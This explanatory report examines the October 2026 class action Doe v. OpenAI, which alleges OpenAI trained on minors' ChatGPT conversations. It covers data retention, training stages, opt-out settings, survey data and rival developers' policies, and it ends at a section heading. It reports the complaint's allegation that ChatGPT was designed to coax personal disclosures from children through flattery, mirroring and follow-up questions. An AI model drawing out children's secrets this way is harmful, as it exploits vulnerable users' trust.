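# Minors' ChatGPT conversations as training data: the allegation in the October 2026 suit Doe v. OpenAI

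## What happens to a ChatGPT conversation, and what minors put into one

A Hawaii mother filed Doe v. OpenAI Foundation, a proposed class action, in federal court in San Francisco on 13 October 2026 on behalf of her 12-year-old daughter and 16-year-old son. She alleges that OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took highly sensitive information from millions of young users without valid consent and trained its models on it.

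The allegations are unproven, and a judge has not yet approved the group the plaintiff asks to represent. This summary relies on press reports, not the complaint. Its account of the training claim comes from Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs*. *Hawaii Mother Sues OpenAI Over Children's Data* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the suit also concerns photos and details about health, emotions and relationships.

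Model training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using example text, so that the examples influence its later answers to everyone. Training is one of several things that can happen to a message after a user sends it, and the others can happen even if OpenAI never trains on that message. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) describes the service as not intended for children under 13 and requires users under 18 to have a parent's or guardian's permission.

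### One message and its uses

In an invented example, a 15-year-old writes to ChatGPT that her stomach hurts every morning before school and that the pain began when her parents separated. She asks whether it could be anxiety.

To answer her, the software splits her message into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts a reply one token at a time. It does this using numbers called weights or parameters, which come from earlier training and do not change when it answers her. Along with the text, OpenAI receives technical data such as her IP address, the type of device and the time.

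OpenAI then keeps the exchange in her chat history until she deletes it. After that, it removes the chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has security or legal reasons to keep it, or has already de-identified the chat and separated it from her account. OpenAI ties this last exception to users who allow the company to improve its models with their content. So if the girl deletes her message a month later, a copy without her name may remain. A temporary chat, which the user has to choose, stays out of the history and out of training, although OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

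Memory is easy to confuse with model training because ChatGPT seems to have learned something in both cases. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that memory consists of details about one user, drawn from past chats, saved notes, files and, on some plans, connected apps such as Gmail. If ChatGPT remembers that the girl's parents have separated, it may use this weeks later when she asks why she sleeps badly, but nobody else's answers change. She can review, correct or delete what ChatGPT remembers, although deleting the original chat does not necessarily delete a memory drawn from it. Training slightly changes the weights used to answer every user, and leaves no entry for her to open and correct.

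The two also have separate switches, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, so turning memory off does not stop training. But when the training setting, labeled "Improve the model for everyone", is on, OpenAI may train on remembered information as well as on the chats.

Other people may read the message too. OpenAI monitors content to prevent fraud, illegal activity and misuse. It says authorised staff and outside service providers may open conversations to investigate abuse or a security incident, help a user or fix a fault, handle legal matters, or improve model performance. Opting out of training removes only the last of these reasons. Some of the outside firms do data annotation, which generally means that people label or rate text so that a model can learn from their judgments. A safety reviewer does not train a model just by reading the girl's message. On the same page, OpenAI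 asks users not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used", though many children go to chatbots to talk about sensitive matters.

On personal accounts, the setting that allows training is on by default, and while it is on, OpenAI may use prompts, replies, images and files. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless they opt out. OpenAI thus says that it trains on users' conversations in general, but only that it "may" use any particular one. The page doesn't give the share of chats OpenAI selects or the criteria it uses.

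### Pre-training and post-training

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists three main sources of information used to build the company's models: public internet content, information from third-party partners, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. The stages of development include data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and further evaluation and improvement after release.

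In pre-training, a model learns to continue text, such as OpenAI's example sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first, the model's guesses are largely random. The training program compares each guess with the word that actually came next, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word. If it gave "right" a probability of 0.02, the error is about 3.9; at 0.5, it is about 0.7. The program repeats this across datasets that OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code section 3111* puts at trillions of tokens.

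After pre-training alone, a model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Given the question about stomach aches, it might produce three more questions in the style of a health forum. In post-training, developers teach it to answer. They typically train it on example conversations with good replies. They also have people or other models rate competing replies, then adjust the weights to make replies like the higher-rated ones more likely.

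The girl's message could in principle be used in pre-training or post-training. In pre-training, it would be one more passage for the model to learn to predict. In post-training, it could serve as a realistic question for which an annotator writes or picks a good answer, and ChatGPT's original reply could become an example to imitate or avoid. The message may also be used indirectly. OpenAI generates synthetic data (artificial training material) using existing information and its own models, but does not specify whether that information includes users' chats.

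OpenAI also does not specify there at which stage of training it uses conversations. The phrase "further training" suggests post-training, since it presupposes a model that people already talk to, but it does not rule out the pre-training of a successor. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune (a further-trained version) of an earlier one. Old conversations could therefore have influenced its weights only if OpenAI put them, or something derived from them, into its training data.

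How much one conversation could affect a model depends on the training stage. A single chat is a tiny fraction of the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Post-training datasets are usually far smaller, so each example has more influence.

### Why a health story without a name can still identify someone

OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its datasets before training. Its *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* mentions "advanced data filtering processes" for this purpose. OpenAI does not claim that the filters catch everything, and it acknowledges in its California summary that some of the data may include personal information.

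Software can find many names, telephone numbers and addresses because they have a recognisable form, but a personal story can identify someone without them. Suppose the girl had added that she goes to the only high school in a small town, wrestles on the school team and had a bowel operation last spring. None of these facts identifies her on its own, but together they could. If the school has 400 pupils, perhaps 200 are girls, five of them wrestle, and one of those five had the operation. A classmate would recognise her at once, and would then also know about the anxiety and the separation. OpenAI could remove the team, the town and the operation as well, but the text would then lose much of the detail that made it a useful example of how teenagers ask for help. Photographs are an even greater problem, since a selfie can identify a person without any words.

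OpenAI commits in its privacy policy not to re-identify de-identified information unless the law requires it. This commitment covers only the company's own conduct. An annotator who happens to know the family could still recognise the story, as could a stranger if a model reproduced the passage. Either would take an unlikely coincidence, but a reader with some local knowledge may be able to supply the identifying details that OpenAI removed.

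### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

The most detailed recent figures are in *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey by Common Sense Media, a US children's advocacy organisation. The research firm SSRS questioned 1,204 US children aged 9 to 17 between 18 and 26 March 2026, and 67% had used a chatbot. Among those aged 9 to 12, who are outside ChatGPT's intended audience under OpenAI's policy, the figure was 58%. When asked which AI tool they used most often, children named ChatGPT far more than any other (40%).

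The survey also asked the 1,032 children who use any kind of AI how often they use it for particular purposes. The table gives the share who had ever used it for each purpose.

| Purpose | All AI users | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information or advice about health or body | 57% | 42% | 60% | 75% |
| Advice on decisions about their future or goals | 49% | 36% | 54% | 64% |
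| Practising conversations or social skills | 40% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 37% | 29% | 39% | 48% |

Many of them do this only occasionally. About 18% of the AI users ask about health or their body at least once a week, and 13% discuss feelings or personal problems that often.

These percentages are shares of AI users; as shares of all children in the survey, the figures for health and for feelings are roughly 49% and 32%. "AI" here includes the automatic summaries above search results, so a child who searched for acne and read the summary could count as having used AI for health information. A child can also ask a health question, such as how much sleep a 14-year-old needs, while revealing very little. The item on feelings or personal problems comes closer to what the Doe suit is about. Common Sense Media is also not neutral in this debate. Maxwell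 reports that its Youth AI Safety Institute called in October 2026 for a pause of ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI's version for users under 18. Common Sense Media does publish its questions and sample sizes, which makes the results easier to check.

*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, gives a much lower figure for emotional use. It draws on a survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted between 25 September and 9 October 2025. Of the teenagers, 64% said they used chatbots. They said they had used them to search for information (57%), for schoolwork (54%), for casual conversation (16%) and for emotional support or advice (12%).

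For the same ages, the Common Sense Media results imply that between 35% and 44% of all teenagers have discussed feelings or personal problems with AI, about three times the 12% Pew found for emotional support. Pew asked half a year earlier and only about chatbots, but the difference in wording probably explains much of the gap. A boy who complains to ChatGPT about a friend is discussing a personal problem, but he may not think of it as getting emotional support. Pew's figure, about one teenager in eight, can serve as a cautious lower estimate.

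There is less evidence about relationships. Hopelab's *Six Reasons Young People Told Us They Go to AI* (2026) cites a nationally representative Rithm Project survey in which 18% of American teenagers used AI for "personal and relational support". Hoodline's *SF Kids Ditch Adults for Chatbots* (2026) reports on a peer-reviewed *JAMA Pediatrics* study in which about 19.2% of adolescents and young adults used chatbots for mental health advice. That group includes adults, so the percentage is not a rate for minors.

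Both larger surveys reached children through their parents. SSRS's *The Common Sense Media Census* (2026) describes inviting parents from the firm's standing panel, and Pew's contractor recruited similarly. Some children may have been less frank as a result, which would make the personal uses look rarer than they are.

The surveys suggest that many minors give chatbots the kind of information the suit describes. If OpenAI draws its training examples broadly from accounts that minors use, some of that information is probably among the candidates. But the surveys don't measure how much of it was used for training. A child who described a panic attack to a chatbot may have been using Google's Gemini, a temporary chat, or an account with the training setting off. Some children will have used a school's ChatGPT Edu workspace, whose content OpenAI does not train on by default. Even where the setting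 permits training, OpenAI may not have selected that chat.

Most children have some idea that chatbots might use what people tell them to train or improve the AI. When Common Sense Media asked them, 71% correctly said this was true, though only 24% were sure. Parents may know less, since some do not know about the conversations at all. In the Pew survey, McClain and colleagues found that about half of parents believed their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

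## The Doe complaint: what it says OpenAI took and used

The mother in the Doe case says that her two children told ChatGPT things of this kind. She is suing as Jane Doe, and the complaint refers to her 12-year-old daughter as MC1 and her 16-year-old son as MC2. The press's information about the children comes from that one document. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Sued in Federal Class Action Over Children's ChatGPT Data* (2026) uses only the complaint. Maxwell follows the San Francisco Chronicle, while Blanco (2026), in *Demanda contra OpenAI*, relies on CNET, Bloomberg Law and a summary from the website Open Class Actions. If these accounts agree on a detail, it is very probably in the complaint, but their agreement is not independent evidence that the event happened.

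### The court and the parties

The case is No. 3:26-cv-11781 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. It names four OpenAI entities as defendants: the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation (formerly OpenAI, Inc.), OpenAI Group PBC, and two limited liability companies, OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI OpCo. OpenAI Group PBC is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits itself to a stated public purpose. The law firms Yetter Coleman, Umberg/Zipser, Sheeren Law and EdTech Law Center represent the family.

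A different Jane Doe sued OpenAI Foundation in a California state court in April 2026, in an unrelated case. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026), she says ChatGPT encouraged her ex-boyfriend's delusions and helped him write false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Doe is the only one of the 13 in federal court.

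### The children's chats

The boy began using ChatGPT in January 2026. By Maxwell's account, he asked it for help with schoolwork and advice about relationships, and sent it pictures of himself and his surroundings. A question about a relationship usually contains information about the other person, who in this case may well be another teenager. That person did not agree to anything when the boy wrote about them, and would belong to the proposed class only if they had also used ChatGPT.

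His sister started in February with questions about dinner and homework, and later asked about her health, her looks and her emotions. In one exchange, which Blanco takes from CNET, she asked why everything made her angry now, especially when her mother asked her for things. ChatGPT gave some possible reasons, thanked her for telling it and added that being 12 was important context. (Blanco gives this line in Spanish translation, so the original wording may differ a little.) She sent selfies because she was worried about acne, and asked about her cheeks and what a normal weight was for her age.

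The girl reportedly told ChatGPT twice that she was 12, and it kept answering, although OpenAI's terms bar children under 13. According to the complaint, a child only has to give a name, say they are at least 13 and click "Continue" to open an account. If the girl opened the account herself, she presumably gave a false age when she signed up.

The reply about being 12 shows that the model used her age in composing an answer. That alone would not close her account or keep her chats out of a training dataset. OpenAI would need a separate process that looks for such statements and acts on them. If OpenAI had one, it apparently did not stop her from using the service. The exchange does not show whether it kept her chats out of training.

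### Did ChatGPT draw the information out?

The complaint alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to draw personal information out of children like these, built a profile of each child, and trained its models on the data. Each of these three allegations could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

The plaintiffs cite features of the product to support their claim about its design. Maxwell lists personalised responses, memory, follow-up questions and a tendency to mirror the user's way of writing. Blanco adds that the chatbot speaks in the first person, flatters the user and ends its replies with questions. The information it allegedly obtained this way includes voice recordings, photos, health details and accounts of family life.

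The plaintiffs can show that many of these features exist by using ChatGPT, but it will be harder to show their purpose and effect. A follow-up question may be necessary for a good answer, just as a pharmacist who hears about a rash will ask how long it has lasted. The girl's progress from homework to acne is consistent with the theory that ChatGPT coaxed her, but also with a child finding the tool useful for one thing and trying it for another. It would help to know what ChatGPT wrote just before she sent the first selfie, because a request for a photo would support the plaintiffs much more than a mere response to one.

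The complaint also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in a July 2025 podcast interview that people, especially young people, use ChatGPT as "a therapist, a life coach". He was arguing that such conversations should have legal protection similar to that for talks with a therapist. The remark is good evidence that OpenAI's leadership knew young people were confiding in the product, but weak evidence that the company built it for that purpose.

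Even if the plaintiffs prove this allegation, they will not have proved that OpenAI trained its models on the conversations. A product that draws out more secrets gives OpenAI more sensitive material to choose from, but the company may or may not have used any of it for training.

### Did OpenAI build profiles of the children?

Blanco connects the profile allegation to ChatGPT's memory function, and OpenAI's own description of its product partly supports the plaintiffs' claim. The details stored about the girl might include her age, her worries about acne and the friction with her mother. Many people would call that a profile, but OpenAI could reply that memory is a convenience and that users can inspect and delete what it stores.

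The dispute may therefore be less about whether OpenAI kept such details than about how it used them. ChatGPT's memory feature is meant to use them in answering the girl herself. If the plaintiffs mean that OpenAI also used them for something else, such as advertising, they would need separate evidence.

This allegation is the easiest of the three to check for an individual child, since the family can open each account and see what ChatGPT has remembered. If a child had memory switched off, little of the allegation would apply to that child, at least as Blanco states it. Checking memory would not show whether OpenAI had trained on the same chats.

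### Did OpenAI train on the children's chats?

The training allegation, which Law360 put in its headline, has the least direct support of any in the complaint. Bot Mutiny's fairly detailed summary of the complaint mentions no training record, internal document or model output that ties either child's chats to a training run. The family's chat history can show what the children wrote and what ChatGPT answered, but not where OpenAI copied the text afterwards.

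The allegation seems to rest on an inference from OpenAI's policies. The plaintiffs say the terms permit OpenAI to use children's data, and OpenAI says it trains on conversations unless the user opts out. But a particular message can have influenced a model only if the training setting was on for that child's account and OpenAI selected and trained on the chat or something derived from it.

The boy's first chats are from January 2026, so they could have influenced only models that OpenAI finished training after that, or existing models that it trained further.

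If a child has had many chats, OpenAI is much more likely to have selected at least one of them than to have selected a particular one. Suppose that OpenAI picks one eligible chat in every hundred at random, and that a child has had 300 chats with the setting on. (Both figures are invented, since OpenAI does not publish its selection rate.) The chance that it picked the chat about anger is 1%, but the chance that it picked at least one of the 300 is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If OpenAI picks one chat in a thousand, the chance that it picked at least one drops to about 26%.

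The inference is much stronger for the whole proposed class. If a million minors each had one eligible chat, and OpenAI trained on one in a thousand, it would have trained on about a thousand of their chats. Unless OpenAI screened out minors' accounts or chats, it would be surprising if it had trained on none of them. OpenAI's own account of its practices therefore makes it plausible that it trained on some children's conversations, but the claim that it trained on these two children's conversations is still a guess, though a reasonable one.

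This gap may not matter much at the start of the case. When a defendant asks a federal judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge generally takes the factual allegations as true and decides whether they make a plausible claim. Plaintiffs who get past that point can demand documents from the defendant, and OpenAI would hold any records of which chats it selected.

### The proposed class and what it asks for

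The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in the United States who clicked "Continue" on ChatGPT's terms while under 18 and then gave OpenAI "one or more tokens of data" through ChatGPT, from November 2022 onward. A child who sent a single message, such as "hi", would qualify, whatever age they entered at sign-up.

The class would include many people who are now adults. Someone who accepted the terms at 17 in ChatGPT's first weeks was 20 or 21 when the mother filed suit. Read literally, the definition also covers someone who accepted the terms at 17 but didn't type a question until 18.

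The complaint refers to "millions of children", which is easy to believe. The United States has roughly 38 million children aged 9 to 17. If just one in ten had accepted the terms, that would be almost four million, and the Common Sense Media survey suggests the real share is higher.

A teenager who turned the training setting off on the first day would still be in the class, because membership depends only on whether OpenAI received data, not on whether it trained models on it. This fits the plaintiffs' main legal argument that a minor's click cannot replace a parent's consent and that the terms are therefore void. Their lead lawyer, Paul Yetter, quoted by Maxwell, says OpenAI treats a child's click as "proof that their parent consented". If a court accepted the plaintiffs' argument, OpenAI would have lacked valid consent under its terms whether or not it trained on the data.

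According to Bot Mutiny, the plaintiffs ask for a jury trial and for the following:

- **A declaration** that OpenAI's way of obtaining parental consent has no legal effect and that the terms are void.
- **Restitution, a constructive trust or disgorgement of profits.** These are ways of taking back an unfair gain. Under a constructive trust, a court treats the defendant as holding property on behalf of the people it belongs to. Disgorgement means handing over the profits.
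- **A stake in OpenAI or its value in cash**, which the plaintiffs want to divide according to how many tokens each child supplied.
- **Punitive damages and attorneys' fees.** Punitive damages go beyond making up for a loss and are meant to punish.

Model training matters most to the demand for a stake in the company. The demand's premise is that the children's data helped make OpenAI valuable, and training is the most obvious way it could have done so. If OpenAI had only stored and answered the chats, the plaintiffs would have to explain how else it gained from them.

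Bot Mutiny's list does not include an order to delete the children's data or retrain any model. Even if the plaintiffs won everything on it, OpenAI would not necessarily have to remove a child's selfies from its servers. A court could order more, and the parties could agree on deletion in a settlement.

### OpenAI's response

OpenAI called the suit "misguided" and pointed to its protections for younger users, according to *OpenAI sued over children safety and data use* (Arntz, 2026). Blanco reports that the company also said it strongly disagreed with the suit.

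OpenAI's broad denial leaves unclear which part of the case it rejects. OpenAI might deny that it trained on the two children's chats, which is a factual question it can look up. Or it might accept that it trains on minors' chats in general but deny that it needed any permission beyond what its terms provide, which is a legal question.

The protections include ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 with additional parental controls, break reminders and alerts to linked parents in some cases of serious self-harm. By then, the children in the Doe case had been using ChatGPT for about six or seven months, and the proposed class goes back to November 2022. The new safeguards may reduce future harm, but they do not retroactively provide the consent that was missing in February.

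Most of these measures, such as alerts and break reminders, apply while a teenager is using ChatGPT, whereas the training allegation concerns what OpenAI does with the conversation afterwards. In October, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk" after tests in which, it reported, the product failed to alert parents to conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. OpenAI disputes those findings and says that its alerts cover limited situations and may miss some concerns.

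Maxwell reports that OpenAI also argues that lawsuits and criticism could push teenagers toward AI services with fewer protections. She gives this argument alongside a statement by an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, that seems to be a response to the state suits rather than this one. The worry is fair where a lawsuit might drive teenagers off ChatGPT altogether, but it is a weaker objection to the training claim, because OpenAI could keep serving teenagers without training on what they write.

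### Where the case stands

The case had barely begun when the mid-October reports appeared. On the day of filing, according to Blanco, it had no assigned judge and no certified class, and other families had nothing to claim yet. Bot Mutiny wrote the next day that no court had ruled on the allegations and that it had seen no answer from OpenAI.

Under the federal rules, a defendant normally has 21 days to respond after the plaintiff formally delivers the complaint. If the plaintiff asks to skip formal delivery and the defendant agrees, the deadline is 60 days from the date of that request. If the family's lawyers sent such a request on 13 October and OpenAI accepted it, its response would be due on 14 December 2026, though the two sides can agree on a later date. OpenAI could respond by asking the judge to dismiss the case. It could also ask the judge to send the dispute to private arbitration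 under a clause in ChatGPT's terms, though the plaintiffs say all of those terms are void. The judge would normally rule on such requests before deciding whether the two children can represent millions of others.

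## OpenAI's training setting: on unless the user turns it off

Whether OpenAI's rules allowed it to train on the two children's chats depends first on the training setting. As of early November 2026, OpenAI says this setting is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so the company can train on a user's conversations unless the user turns it off.

That list leaves out Go, a cheaper subscription. OpenAI's general rule probably covers it, because in August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it may train on content from its "services for individuals" and made no exception for any plan.

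By contrast, OpenAI does not train on content from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces unless the organisation agrees to share it. The same default applies to the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. If a child asks about panic attacks in another company's app that runs on the API, OpenAI does not train on the question by default, though that company may have its own rules.

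### The setting since 2022

The proposed class goes back to November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and users had fewer choices about training. OpenAI added the first training switch in April 2023, but it also turned off chat history, so a teenager who wanted to return to old maths help had a good reason to leave training on. Beebom, a technology site, complained that this felt punitive, and that OpenAI had a separate privacy portal where people could refuse training and keep their history but did not promote it inside ChatGPT.

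OpenAI later separated chat history from training, so users can now refuse training without losing their history, but training stayed on by default. TechRadar's *Your ChatGPT data automatically trains its AI models* describes the current setting as on by default for Free and Plus users. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* found the same division between consumers and business customers in December 2024.

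OpenAI's policy page of 13 March 2026 and its US privacy policy of 18 May 2026 both still let the company train on individuals' content unless they opt out. A newer privacy policy took effect on 10 September 2026 with the same rule, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, a machine-written summary.

### Ways to opt out

The most direct way to turn training off is the switch in Settings, under Data controls. For a signed-in user, the choice applies to the whole account, on the web and on phones. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the parent may manage the setting.

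A user can also opt out by clicking "do not train on my content" in OpenAI's privacy portal. In March 2026, a portal request also covered Sora, OpenAI's video service, while the ChatGPT setting did not. Neither method changes a separate setting in Codex, the company's coding tool, for training on a user's wider coding environment.

People who use ChatGPT without signing in can also turn training off, but ChatGPT saves their choice only in that browser. A boy who does this on the family laptop would have to do it again on his phone.

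The November article and OpenAI's undated help article *What if I want to keep my history on* both describe a separate control for sharing voice mode data for training. Neither says whether that control is on or off by default. The Doe complaint reportedly lists voice recordings among the data OpenAI took, so for any child who talked to ChatGPT aloud, the main switch's setting alone may not determine whether OpenAI could train on the recordings.

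OpenAI does not train on a Temporary Chat while it remains temporary, even if the account's training setting is on. If the user saves the chat, OpenAI treats it as a regular chat that follows the account's settings, according to the company's early December 2026 article on consumer data. A temporary chat creates no memories, but it can use existing ones if the user chooses a personalised version at the start.

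### What opting out does not do

OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out. If the mother in the Doe case had turned the setting off on the day she sued, that promise would not have covered about nine months of her son's chats. OpenAI does not explicitly say that it keeps selecting training examples from older conversations, but its wording allows it to.

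OpenAI also does not explain whether a message added to an old chat after the user opts out counts as new, which matters because many people return to the same long chat for weeks. According to the November article, the training setting "continues to apply" to archived chats, which could mean that turning it off protects saved chats as well. The August promise about new conversations is narrower, so a careful user would rely on that one and start a fresh chat.

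Turning off the setting does not delete saved chats, disable memory, or change models that OpenAI has already trained.

Feedback is the exception a child could most easily trigger by accident. If a user who has opted out gives a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. For example, if a girl who has opted out writes 20 messages about how little she has been eating and then gives one kind reply a thumbs up, OpenAI may train on all 20. The August version of the policy page mentions this exception. The March 2026 version did not, although OpenAI may have stated it elsewhere at the time.

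OpenAI may also use content from sessions under Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, to improve its models even when the setting is off. This exception matters much less here because few children are likely to be in the programme.

### Health chats and ordinary chats about health

OpenAI has changed its rules on health conversations during 2026, and they are now looser than they were in January.

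On 7 January, OpenAI announced a separate space for health questions, where users could connect medical records and fitness apps (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Healthcare Innovation's *Will Users Share More Personal Health Data With ChatGPT Health?* quotes the company's promise not to train its foundation models, the general models behind ChatGPT, on conversations in that space. OpenAI made the same promise for files and memories in *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a help article from the first half of 2026. One answer in that article qualifies the promise with "by default" but doesn't describe any exceptions.

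The promise covered only a small part of what people told ChatGPT about their health. Access to the Health space was limited, with a waiting list. Even among people who had access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). If someone asked a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT might offer to move the conversation to Health, but the user could decline.

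That July post announced that adults in the United States could now connect their health data once and let ChatGPT use it in any conversation. OpenAI promised not to train on the connected data, or on conversations that used it, "regardless of the model-training setting". All other conversations, including those about health, followed the ordinary setting.

OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice*, updated on 19 November, no longer includes the promise about conversations. The notice still says that OpenAI does not train its foundation models on the synced data itself. But OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to this data, and content derived from it, depending on the user's training setting. The stated reason is to make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant". OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help article from about 1 December 2026, gives the same rule and tells users who object to turn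 off "Improve the model for everyone".

In practice, a conversation about the data can contain the data itself. If a user connects a blood test and asks why she is always tired, ChatGPT might answer that her iron is low and give the figure. Even if OpenAI does not train on the lab record, it may train on the reply, which contains the result, if her setting is on.

The November notice does not explain what happens to conversations that people had under the July promise. OpenAI also does not confirm that the original promise about training still holds for chats from the original Health space. Those chats remain in a separate project that keeps the old space's "segmented controls", but OpenAI's only example of these controls concerns memory.

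The stricter rules probably made little difference to minors while they were in force, because the July version was for adults only. The December article says parents can turn Health off on linked teenagers' accounts, which implies that some teenagers can now use it, under the looser rule. Press reports of the Doe complaint do not mention the Health feature. If the 12-year-old asked about acne and her weight in ordinary chats, the same OpenAI rules applied to those questions as to her questions about dinner.

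### Five messages under the current rules

Suppose the 15-year-old with the stomach aches has a 19-year-old brother with a personal Plus account. The example uses an adult to avoid any special arrangements for teenagers. In one week of December 2026, the older brother asks ChatGPT about panic attacks in five separate chats. The training setting is on when he sends the first message. He turns it off that evening and leaves it off.

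| Message | Do OpenAI's published rules permit training on it? |
|---|---|
| Monday, before he opts out | Yes. His later opt-out covers only new conversations. |
| Tuesday, after he opts out | No. |
| Wednesday, in a Temporary Chat | No. With the setting on, the answer would be the same unless he saved the chat. |
| Thursday, in a new chat where he gives the reply a thumbs up | Yes, and on the rest of that conversation too. |
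| Friday, in a chat that uses medical records he has connected through Health | No, because the setting is off. With it on, OpenAI could train on the conversation but not on the synced records. |

Apart from the medical records, the table would be the same whatever the messages were about. If he had sent Friday's message in August with the setting on, it would have been kept out of training under the July promise.

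### What OpenAI removes before training

When the rules permit training, the remaining protection is what OpenAI removes from the text beforehand. OpenAI has always qualified its promises to remove personal information. In spring 2023, under pressure from European regulators, it said it aimed to remove private data from its training data "where feasible", as The Decoder reported. In March and August 2026, it described taking "steps to reduce" personal information before training. In the undated *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in*, OpenAI offers to remove personal identifiers "wherever possible".

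In July 2026 OpenAI named some of these steps. It excludes sources that collect large amounts of personal data, filters what remains and removes duplicates. The first step applies to sources such as websites that list people's addresses, so it does little for chats. Removing duplicates lowers the risk that a model will repeat a passage, but it won't help much here either, since a child who confides something to ChatGPT has usually written it only once. The filter is therefore the main protection for a private conversation.

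OpenAI has built at least one such filter. Its *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) introduced Privacy Filter, which the company says can distinguish a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. OpenAI released a version on 22 April 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *OpenAI's New Privacy Filter* (2026), the tool detects items such as names, addresses, account numbers and private dates, and can mask them before the text goes any further. OpenAI's August article about training on conversations does not mention Privacy Filter, so it is unclear whether users' chats pass through it.

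OpenAI promises to reduce personal information and remove identifiers, but it doesn't promise to remove facts about health or feelings, such as a girl's account of making herself vomit after dinner.

OpenAI also doesn't say how often its filters miss something, how it treats faces in photos, whether filtering happens before human annotators see a chat, or whether it filters minors' chats more strictly. It sets no fixed limit on how long it keeps training data. The July article says only that OpenAI keeps this data as long as "reasonably necessary" and reviews the need periodically.

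In its January post about Health, OpenAI made what sounds like a stronger claim, listing "training our models not to retain personal information from user chats" among its existing protections. It did not explain how this works or how well. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes training models to refuse requests for private information about people. That is useful, but a model may still have learned the information it refuses to repeat.

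### How other developers compare

OpenAI's default is normal for the industry. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford study, compared the policies of six large US developers using 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025. It concluded that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception until August 2025, when it announced a switch from opt-in to opt-out.

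| Developer and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Clear way to opt out | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Apparently | Not specified | Unclear whether it accepts them |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes | Yes | Does not accept them |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | Trains on chats of those aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | No separate rule found |
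| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | Does not train on signed-in users under 18 |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | No separate rule found |

The entry for Amazon's default is based on a notice in the chat window because Amazon's written policies did not cover it. Two other entries are "unclear" because the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent on whether Google offers a clear opt-out and whether Amazon accepts teenagers.

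OpenAI's documents from late 2026 still support King and colleagues' entries for the company's default and opt-out. Their entry for minors is out of date because the August 2026 article has a rule for linked teenagers. The entries for the other five companies describe 2025 policies, and King and colleagues warn that such policies change often.

The paper's abstract says that four of the six companies appear to include children's chats in training. The paper infers this about OpenAI because the company accepted users from age 13 and its policies did not mention treating minors differently. That is a reasonable reading of what the rules allowed, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI did, because a company can leave data out without announcing it. Google is also among the four, even though its policy required teenagers to opt in first.

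The paper criticises giving business customers by default a protection that individual consumers have to ask for. The researchers also found the rules hard to piece together, and for OpenAI alone they had to read six documents, including four pages of frequently asked questions. A 12-year-old is unlikely to read all of that, and most parents probably won't either.

The companies differed in how much personal detail they said they kept. Only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal data from chats before training, including names, phone numbers and "sensitive personal data". It also said it blurred faces in images and did not train on the contents of uploaded files. Anthropic kept chats for 30 days if a user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise.

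Microsoft's policy on minors is the most useful comparison for the Doe case because it shows that a developer can exclude teenagers it knows about and still train on adults' chats by default. But the exclusion works only if the company has the user's correct age, so it could easily miss a child who claimed to be an adult when signing up.

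## Teenagers' accounts: who decides whether their chats are used

A parent who links a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own can manage the setting that controls whether the teenager's chats are used for training. *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, an OpenAI help page from late November 2026, lists that setting as on by default for linked teenagers, as it is for adults. The late October version of the page, from about two weeks after the mother filed the Doe suit, listed the same default. Linking the accounts therefore doesn't keep a teenager's chats out of training unless the parent also turns the setting off.

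### Linking a parent's account

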